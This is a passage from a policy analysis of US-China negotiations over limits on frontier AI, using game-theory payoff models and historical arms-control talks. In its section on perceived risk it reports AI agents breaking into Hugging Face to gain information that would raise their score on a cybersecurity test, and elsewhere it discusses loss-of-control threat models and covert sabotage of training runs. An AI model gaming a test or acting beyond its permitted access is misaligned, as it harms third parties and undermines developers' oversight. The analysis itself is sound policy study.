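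China has also created its own international venue. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO is outside the United Nations, that the UN Secretary-General attended the signing, and that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization,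 With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

WAICO lets China shape standards and build relationships with other countries without needing anything from the United States. It is a weak substitute for a deal on frontier AI. The United States is not a member, so WAICO's decisions will not slow American laboratories or give China information about what is happening inside them.

### Waiting for parity

If China expects to be stronger later, it has a reason to refuse limits now. A deal signed today could preserve the American advantage, while one signed after China catches up would treat the two countries as equals. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* similarly argues that neither government will sign anything that preserves the other's advantage.

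China has taken this position on nuclear weapons. In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed it to join arms control talks with Russia. Fu Cong, who then headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, replied that China would gladly join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China then had about 320 warheads and the United States had 5,800, counting retired ones. By 2025 China had around 600, and the ministry still called the demand that China join talks unreasonable and unrealistic.

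China made an exception in 1996, when it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests although it was nowhere near parity with the United States. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, but evidently thought it had learned enough. China might likewise accept some limits on AI once its models are good enough for its purposes.

China could wait safely with a small nuclear arsenal because a few hundred warheads can deter an attack by thousands. Nobody knows whether a country with slightly worse AI has similar protection, which is a weakness in comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

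How long Beijing should wait depends on the danger of waiting, which another set of invented numbers can show. Suppose a deal is worth 30 to Beijing today and would be worth 50 at parity, five years from now. Suppose also that in each year of waiting there is a probability p of something that makes the later deal worthless, such as a catastrophe or a decisive American lead. Waiting is then worth 50 × (1 − p)^5. This equals 30 when p is about 10%, so Beijing should sign now if it thinks the yearly risk is higher than that. If parity were ten years away, a yearly risk of 5% would be enough. (The calculation ignores what China gains or loses during the wait itself.)

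Epoch AI expects no parity in chips this decade, which makes waiting look worse. But Chinese leaders may be more optimistic about Huawei than Epoch is, or may care more about parity in models, which is much closer. They may also think the risk of catastrophe is near zero. In any of these cases, they could reasonably decide to wait.

There is also a good argument that the follower should want a deal more than the leader does. A freeze stops the leader from pulling further ahead and gives the follower time to catch up in whatever the deal doesn't cover. A fixed ceiling on capability would let China close the gap in models, and an equal cap on the size of training runs would bind American companies first, because they have the chips to exceed it. China would also gain from a 90-day delay for both sides if Huawei kept making chips in the meantime.

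Which argument is right depends on what the deal would freeze. Beijing should dislike a freeze on each country's stock of chips, which would lock in an American advantage of seven or eight to one, but a shared limit on capability should appeal to it if it trusts the Americans to comply. A pause in American progress would also leave Chinese developers with less new work to copy, though they would have less need to copy it.

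### Sabotage as an alternative

A government that fears losing the race could also threaten to sabotage the leading project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe this form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. It argues that because either outcome threatens a rival's survival, the rival will act before the project succeeds. The rival might covertly spoil training runs or, in the extreme case, destroy data centers. If every state expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

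A credible threat of this kind would be most valuable to the country that is behind. Beijing would have less to fear from American progress, so it would need a deal less. Washington would expect to gain less from racing, so it might accept stricter limits.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. They think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also think neither country's spies would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state might even respond to the threat by speeding up its AI development, because once it had superintelligence it could prevent the attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might strike by mistake.

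Mazarr also rejects the Cold War analogy. Nuclear peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

Defenders of MAIM can answer some of these objections. One insider or one piece of malicious code might repeatedly ruin the training run that matters, so a saboteur would not have to hit hundreds of targets. The largest data centers take years to build and are visible to satellites, which makes it harder to race ahead by surprise. To reduce the chance of a wider war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate and that companies build large data centers far from cities. A government could also announce a narrower threshold, such as handing AI research over to AI systems.

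The most feasible kind of sabotage is also the least effective deterrent. If a training run fails and the company blames its own engineers, the project is delayed, but the other government doesn't learn that it was sabotaged. To deter a rival, a state has to reveal what it can do, and the rival can then fix the weakness. Sabotage therefore looks more like a way for China to delay an American project than a stable substitute for an agreement.

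Mazarr sees little sign that either country is thinking in these terms. According to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and do not see a decisive defeat approaching. Mazarr agrees with them that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, and suggests that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. That reassurance would weaken if progress became sudden, which could happen if AI systems took over most AI research.

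### Loss of control and "containment"

Xi has spoken publicly about the danger. In July he devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety, according to Xiao, and called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also said governments must "ensure that AI is always under human control". This sounds like a concern about losing control of AI, but parts of the speech can also be read as covering more than that. Xi asked for AI to be "secure and controllable", a phrase Chinese officials have used for years about technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

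Chinese scholars are more explicit. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast capabilities are growing. Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to assess the risk of losing control of AI agents. Cai Cuihong argues that both countries may become less safe the harder each seeks safety in a technological lead. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

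China's tone changes when Americans propose a slowdown. In September, in his first essay on pacing, Amodei called for cooperating with China but also for slowing it down, partly by keeping the chip restrictions. China's Foreign Ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, the AP reported. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. But a day after the ministry's statement, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI.

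These reactions are compatible. The essay did propose to hold China back, so calling it containment was partly fair, and the ministry did not deny that AI is dangerous in the remarks quoted. Beijing may accept the danger and still reject a remedy that leaves China permanently behind. It may also use the word "containment" to avoid discussing limits. A proposal that slowed both countries equally and left out the chip restrictions would better test Beijing's willingness to accept limits, but Washington has not made one.

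Xiao criticizes Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions and controls, and Beijing for requesting substantive technical talks without publishing an agenda or goals for them. As a result, many of the proposed topics come from the American side. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising first topic, and advises against new sanctions just before a meeting.

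### Who decides in Beijing

A major commitment would need Xi's approval, but outsiders know little about who advises him on AI or whose advice he follows. The public record shows several bodies handling different parts of the problem. The Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue, Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent during trade talks, and Reuters put its questions about the H200 imports to the industry ministry and the state planning commission. Their goals may differ, since officials responsible for growth might resist a cap on training that security officials would welcome.

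The Chinese experts who know most about frontier AI have little formal power. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, with technical knowledge in companies and universities and authority in government. Leading Chinese AI thinkers helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) say in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association faces substantial challenges at home.

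It is also unclear whether China's leaders expect superintelligence. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is less central to Chinese thinking, and that Beijing treats AI mainly as a tool for economic growth. This may be changing. According to Xiao, DeepSeek chief executive Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have recently discussed general intelligence in public. If the leadership still thinks of AI as an ordinary industrial technology, it would see a halt as giving up growth to prevent an accident it does not expect.

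Speeches and scholarly essays cannot show for certain how seriously the leadership takes the danger, especially when they are written partly for foreign readers. Decisions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. Beijing has given up hundreds of thousands of useful chips for the sake of self-sufficiency, but it has made no comparable public sacrifice to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, such as delaying a Chinese model that failed a safety test.

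## When both governments would gain from a shared limit

How much either government would give up for a limit on frontier AI depends partly on how dangerous it thinks racing is. If racing could end in a catastrophe for both countries, each has a reason to want the other to slow down. Whether it also has a reason to slow down itself depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game.

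### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

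An invented example shows how the same contest can be either game. Two equally capable countries are trying to build superintelligence. Victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0, provided the winner keeps control of its system. If both countries work slowly and carefully, each has a 50% chance of winning, with no risk of losing control. A country that races against a careful rival raises its chance of winning to 80%. But if a racing country wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms each country by an amount C.

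A country that races alone therefore has a 68% chance of a safe victory and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth 68 − 0.12C. Restraint alongside a restrained rival is worth 50. If C is 100, racing is worth 56, so the country races. If C is 300, racing is worth only 32, so it holds back. The switch comes at a C of 150. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

| What the country does | Value if C = 100 | Value if C = 300 |
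|---|---|---|
| Races while the other holds back | 56 | 32 |
| Holds back, and so does the other | 50 | 50 |
| Races, and so does the other | 27.5 | −2.5 |
| Holds back while the other races | 8 | −16 |

With C at 100 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and with C at 300 it is a trust game. Both games have a bargaining range because each country prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. The deal is harder to keep in the prisoner's dilemma, where a country gains 6 by secretly breaking it, so it needs inspections and a penalty large enough to remove that gain. In the trust game, a country that cheats on a complying partner loses 18, so each side mainly needs reassurance that the other will comply.

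Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma strictly implies only that an agreement would need enforcement, though people who use the term often mean that no agreement is possible. There is no zone of possible agreement if one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) calls it "deadlock" when both sides have this preference.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, gives a simple test for whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. Suppose the first country to build general AI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Speeding up alone then adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected reward, but causes an expected loss of c for both countries. The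 game is a prisoner's dilemma if the added reward is larger than c, and a trust game if it is smaller. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding catastrophic risks to its model could make cooperation possible.

### How large the feared loss has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead and calculate how large C must be before each would stop racing. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

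- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in compute, research and economic size. It is zero if the countries are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both countries. It can be larger than 1, which means that a catastrophe is worse than victory is good.
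- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and who is best placed to build it. In the equations, it controls how much an advantage counts. With σ at 0.1, a country that races against an equal but careful rival wins 82% of the time. With σ at 0.2, it wins only 68% of the time.

Each government either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. A country that pauses can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a full halt. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of control. The results depend on this figure, which is an informed guess.

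There are four possible results:

- Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe.
- The countries are in a trust game, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- Both pause, because each would do so even if the other raced.
- Only the leader pauses. It fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it.

The fourth result requires a capability gap. For two equal countries, the paper's formulas put the boundaries between the others at these values of C:

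| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Trust game | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier because coming second is less disastrous. More uncertainty has the same effect because racing does less to improve a country's odds. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the first boundary in the top row would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9.

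None of these thresholds is very high for an event that might kill everyone. A government that believed in a 15% risk would almost certainly put C above 1.6, and so would not be in a prisoner's dilemma against an equal rival. The more important question is whether governments believe the risk is anywhere near 15%.

The case in which only the leader pauses may be closest to the current situation, since the United States is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does. By the paper's formulas, the country behind gets a payoff of 0.21 if it races while the leader pauses, but 0.12 if it pauses too. It would therefore refuse a deal that consisted only of an equal pause, so such a deal has no bargaining range.

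The leader, however, would gain 0.37 from the rival's pause, while the rival would lose 0.09. Agreement becomes possible if the leader also offers something, such as access to chips, that would set the leader back by less than 0.37 and benefit the rival by more than 0.09. Nobody can convert months of lead or numbers of chips into the model's capability gap, so these figures do not estimate what Washington should offer. They show why the country that is behind might demand something extra in return for accepting a limit that treats both sides equally.

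The model's assumptions also favor agreement. It assumes that if both countries pause, their chances of winning are the same as if both race, but the risk disappears, so a mutual pause is always better for both. In reality, a pause would postpone medical and economic benefits, and the leading country might fear that its lead would shrink. The model therefore cannot show that the United States and China have a bargaining range, only when restraint would hold without enforcement.

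### "The Manhattan Trap"

Some Americans want the US government to build superintelligence before China does, through a project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a program for general AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind this idea are also reasons not to race. They assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage large enough to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about survival.

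On those assumptions, a rival might attack the project before it succeeded, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack, and find problems with each. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but the enormous data centers it needs would be hard to hide. Or rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

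They also argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. But AI would be hardest to control during a sudden jump, since methods that worked on weaker systems might fail and there would be little time to develop new ones. If control failed, the country that built the system would itself be at risk, because the system could defeat any army, including that country's own.

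Even if the United States kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would gain enormous power over other Americans. Winning the race could then destroy the democracy that victory was supposed to protect. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but it may not deter the leaders who would hold that power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game, so inspections do not have to be perfect. In the invented example, if C is 300, a country should hold back if it sees at least a 43% chance that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 15% if C is 500 and rises to about 94% if C is 160, just above the switching point. Weak verification might therefore satisfy a government that is very worried about a catastrophe but not one that is only slightly worried.

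The two authors also give a case in which racing is rational. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which Washington considers just as bad as losing control. Washington would then build it. If inspections cut its estimate of the Chinese risk below 10%, it would stop.

The argument is weaker if military power from AI grows gradually, as many Chinese experts expect. Both governments would then have less reason to race for a decisive advantage or to fear a sudden loss of control. Beijing might see an agreement to halt as a large sacrifice to guard against an unlikely event.

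### Why leaders might race anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers arms control around superintelligence extremely unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that governments worried enough about AI to take safety seriously would also realize that military and economic dominance was at stake. He argues that a government a few months behind might never catch up, and that breaking out of a deal would be too easy. If he is right, the beliefs that raise C also make victory look more valuable, so growing alarm may not make governments more willing to accept limits.

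The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who writes that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building superintelligence might be the same as using it. If a rival secretly succeeded, it would be too late to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%.

The post replies that the threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe would be k times as bad as victory is good, and the rival is holding back, restraint is better whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + k). That gives Ash's 50% if k is 1, but 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a country cannot lose to a rival that is not racing. It does affect how sure a government must be that the rival has stopped. Ash has therefore given a strong argument for better inspection,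 but not for racing against a restrained rival.

Leaders may not believe the risk is high. In the invented example, a government that estimated the risk at 1% instead of 15% would race against a careful rival unless a catastrophe was more than 36 times as bad as victory was good. Trump called Amodei's September warning a hoax, which suggests his estimate is closer to 1% than to 15%, although a public remark is weak evidence of what a president believes.

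The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that they share one assessment, and leave differing perceptions to future work. Suppose C is 300, and Washington puts the risk at 15% while Beijing puts it at 1%. Mutual restraint would then be worth 52.5 more than mutual racing to Washington, but only 3.5 more to Beijing. Beijing would still accept a deal that placed no burden on it, but if inspections reduced its payoff by more than 3.5, the range of possible agreements would be empty.

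A country that is ahead may also expect to win safely. If it has a 70% chance of winning and considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, then on the post's assumptions it prefers racing to a mutual halt whenever it puts the risk below about 4%. Such a government would refuse a halt even with perfect inspection. Leaders may also have personal reasons to refuse, as a reader commented on the post. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, and a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging might be unwilling to wait for it.

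Disbelief in the danger is probably the most important of these objections at present. Aschenbrenner's and Ash's arguments concern governments that already take the danger seriously, and neither Trump nor Xi has clearly done so.

### Perceived risk in 2026

The limits both countries would sign depend on how dangerous they think it is to keep racing, which may differ from how dangerous it actually is. An accident could change their view without changing the actual risk, by revealing a danger that was there all along.

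OpenAI's accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, was such a case. ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information that would help them score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but said no customer data was compromised. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, to help investigate and contain it.

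The break-in gave officials a real example of AI agents escaping their developer's control, but they could have drawn opposite conclusions from it. An official worried about accidents might see it as a reason for limits. Another might notice that the agents had broken into a technology company without anyone telling them to, and conclude that the country with the best agents would have a powerful weapon. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the same event could raise both C and W.

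Xi had begun to sound more worried about AI before Reuters reported the break-in on 21 July, so that news cannot explain the change. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong. Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), delivered in Shanghai on 17 July, mentions "inherent and secondary risks".

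DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* suggests that the word "inherent" may reflect concern about models behaving unpredictably. It also cites an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a day before the Shanghai speech, in which human control includes preserving human judgment and power in general. The catastrophe Xi has in mind may therefore differ from the one in the American models. In the speech, Xi also encouraged open-source AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", neither of which is a call for strict limits on development.

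It is harder to show that the July incident changed either government's position. Washington proposed its alert system for AI incidents two months later, and within a week of that both governments agreed to a channel for incidents. The timing and subject are consistent with a link, but the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and Washington had other reasons to want them. Ten days before the break-in became public, former US officials were saying that talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

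The incident may have helped turn a general dialogue into a specific channel, but it did not produce limits. The American proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

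As governments become more worried about the risk, the bargaining range can widen even while both keep racing. In the invented example with C at 300, a country facing a careful rival switches from racing to restraint when it puts the risk at about 9%. If an accident raised its estimate from 2% to 6%, it would keep racing. But its gain from mutual restraint would triple, from 7 to 21, so it might accept inspections that it would previously have refused.

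## How positions met or missed in earlier arms control

Washington's and Beijing's reservation points on AI are secret, but those from several older negotiations are now known, because archives have opened or because codebreakers read a delegation's instructions at the time. We can therefore compare what governments demanded with what they would have accepted, and see whether failed talks had a bargaining range at all.

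### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the United States hosted the main naval powers in Washington to end a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then dominated war at sea. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed to stop building capital ships for ten years and to fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. Japan wanted a ratio of 10:10:7.

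Japanese planners calculated that they needed at least 70% of their opponent's naval strength to win a war in the western Pacific, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. The US Navy had reached much the same conclusion, so it wanted to keep Japan at 60%.

Neither government had a good alternative to a deal. Japan could keep building warships, but the cost was straining its finances and the United States could outbuild it. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from a Japanese government archive, gives money and good relations with Washington as the reasons Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, gave way. Hughes represented the richer country, but its Congress wanted to spend less on the navy.

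Kato publicly asked for "slightly greater than 60 percent". Hughes quoted the statement in a U.S. State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, and told the ambassador to press Tokyo to accept the American ratio.

Hughes soon learned how far Japan would go. A secret American office under Herbert Yardley was reading Japanese diplomatic cables, and on 2 December it decoded one that Tokyo had sent four days earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, the cable authorized Kato to accept 10:6 if pressed. The version Yardley later published in *The American Black Chamber* (1931) also includes an intermediate fallback of 10:6.5. If Kato had to go down to 10:6, he was to seek a guarantee that the other powers would not strengthen their Pacific defenses, so Japan's reservation point covered Pacific defenses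 as well as the ratio.

Hughes held out for 10:6, and Kato accepted it later that month. In return, the three countries agreed not to expand their bases and fortifications across much of the Pacific. This made it harder for the American and British navies to operate near Japan early in a war. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Hughes thought the concession gave up little because he did not expect Congress to pay for the fortifications anyway. Negotiators use the term "issue linkage" for this kind of trade, in which a concession on one subject depends on a concession on another.

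Yardley's work probably mattered less than legend has it. U.S. State Department records trace the fortifications clause to a private talk between Kato and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, on 1 December, a day before Yardley's office decoded the cable. Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, soon heard something similar without the help of codebreaking. He reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Japan's foreign minister would yield on the ratio as part of a wider settlement that included fortifications. The cable may have given Hughes the confidence to refuse 10:6.5. That would have changed where the deal fell within the range both sides could accept, but that range already existed.

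Battleships took years to build in shipyards that were hard to hide, so compliance was fairly easy to check and the treaty needed no inspectors. But the powers could not agree on how many cruisers each might have, and competition soon shifted to cruisers.

### The nuclear test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated for almost five years to ban all nuclear tests, but the treaty they signed banned only some of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects 65 declassified American documents that show how the positions moved.

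The United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to want a nuclear test ban. Radioactive fallout had caused protests around the world. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and Moscow worried especially about West Germany. American advisers believed a ban would preserve their country's technical lead. If the talks failed, both sides could go on testing, as they did in 1961 and 1962, when they exploded more than 200 weapons between them.

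The main obstacle was underground testing. Seismographs could detect distant explosions but could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. Soviet leaders saw this as spying. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Americans considered a promise to disarm empty without adequate control, while the Soviets thought inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage.

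The argument came down to the number of inspections on Soviet territory each year:

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | About 100, discussed only within the US government | "No large number" |
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, but privately 5 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7, but privately 5 or 6 | 3 |
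| July 1963 | Willing to drop underground tests from the treaty | 0 |

The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to inspect a fifth of all unidentified shocks above a certain size, which implies about 100 such shocks a year. If Moscow hid five tests among them and inspecting a test site always exposed the test, 20 random inspections would have a 68% chance of catching at least one test, while three would have a 14% chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious sites would do better. If improved instruments cut the number of unidentified shocks to 35, seven inspections would cover a fifth of them and work about as well as 20 among 100.

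Better science lowered the American demand for inspections. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. In 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser used their data to argue that inspectors would have to look at about 1,715 shocks a year to have a real chance of catching very small tests. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the data, but the Air Force's work was so secret that finding the error took years. By 1962, a new American research program had found fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions, and better ways to detect explosions.

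The United States lowered its quota in stages, and each reduction suggested that the previous minimum had not been a real one, which gave Moscow little reason to believe in the new one. In January 1963 the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that Washington had halved its quota because the earlier one had no foundation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

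A misunderstanding made this worse. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept two or three inspections, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Dean remembered suggesting eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. Khrushchev then found the Americans asking for about three times as many inspections as he had accepted.

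Fisher and Ury use these talks in *Getting to Yes* to show what is wrong with bargaining over positions. They point out that the two sides fought over the number of inspections without having defined an inspection. It could have meant one person looking around for a day or a large team staying for a month. A few thorough inspections might have been worth more to Washington than many brief ones.

The negotiators knew about this problem but could not agree on what to settle first. On 22 January the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin would not discuss the technical details of automatic monitoring stations until the Americans accepted a quota of three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted the opposite order. In a joint letter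 to Khrushchev, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they wrote that they could hardly settle the number of inspections before the procedures.

By then Washington was publicly asking for seven and Moscow was offering three, but the real gap was probably smaller. Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five, though the documents contain no sign that Moscow would go above three. If three was its true maximum, there was no bargaining range on the number alone. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, could not tell whether it was. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he suggested that Khrushchev might not want a treaty at all, might be driving a hard bargain, or might be unable to go higher for internal political reasons.

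Wiesner also proposed accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two that inspectors could use only in the Kuril Islands. On average, 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in this remote chain, which had no important military bases. The plan would give Washington about as much deterrence against cheating as five ordinary inspections, but it should have been much less threatening to Moscow because inspectors would see little of military value on the two extra visits.

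In June, Wiesner gave the American envoy, Averell Harriman, a longer version of the plan. When Harriman reached Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

Within ten days the negotiators had agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Because it left out underground tests, each side could detect the banned explosions from outside the other's territory, and the treaty needed no inspectors. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of 1961 almost as soon as it happened.

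Eisenhower proposed a version of this limited ban in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the early summer of 1963. Detection technology cannot explain why he changed his mind. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarreling with China, which was preparing its first nuclear test. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing.

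Kennedy also had to satisfy conservative senators, who wanted stricter inspection, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, who wanted to keep testing. Moscow might have accepted a treaty with five inspections, only for the Senate to reject it. The chiefs supported the limited treaty on condition that underground testing continued and that the government improved its monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the superpowers kept developing new weapons through underground tests.

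### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

By the late 1960s both superpowers could photograph each other's missile bases from space, so the Soviet Union could accept limits on its missiles without accepting inspectors. Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it can use to check compliance without entering another state's territory.

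The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. Moscow wanted to start with missile defenses, where it feared falling behind American technology. Washington also wanted to limit offensive missiles, because the Soviet Union was quickly adding more while the United States had stopped. Without a deal, each side would have paid for defenses and then for more missiles to get through the other's. President Nixon could not be sure of getting his defenses built if the talks failed, since the program had survived in the Senate in 1969 by a single vote. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to handle both subjects together, another case of issue linkage.

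The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements a year later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. An interim agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. The United States accepted the lower number partly because it had more bombers and better missile technology.

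The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. Silos are large and take many months to dig, but spare missiles could be stored indoors, and satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The limits therefore only partly covered what each side feared.

The two sides were furthest apart on multiple warheads. In 1970 Washington proposed banning missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, but insisted on inspections that it expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow proposed to ban making and deploying these missiles but not testing them. Continued testing would have let Soviet engineers catch up with American ones, and Washington had no way to check what Soviet factories were making. The final deal did not limit multiple warheads, and over the following decade both countries added thousands of warheads without exceeding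 the launcher limits.

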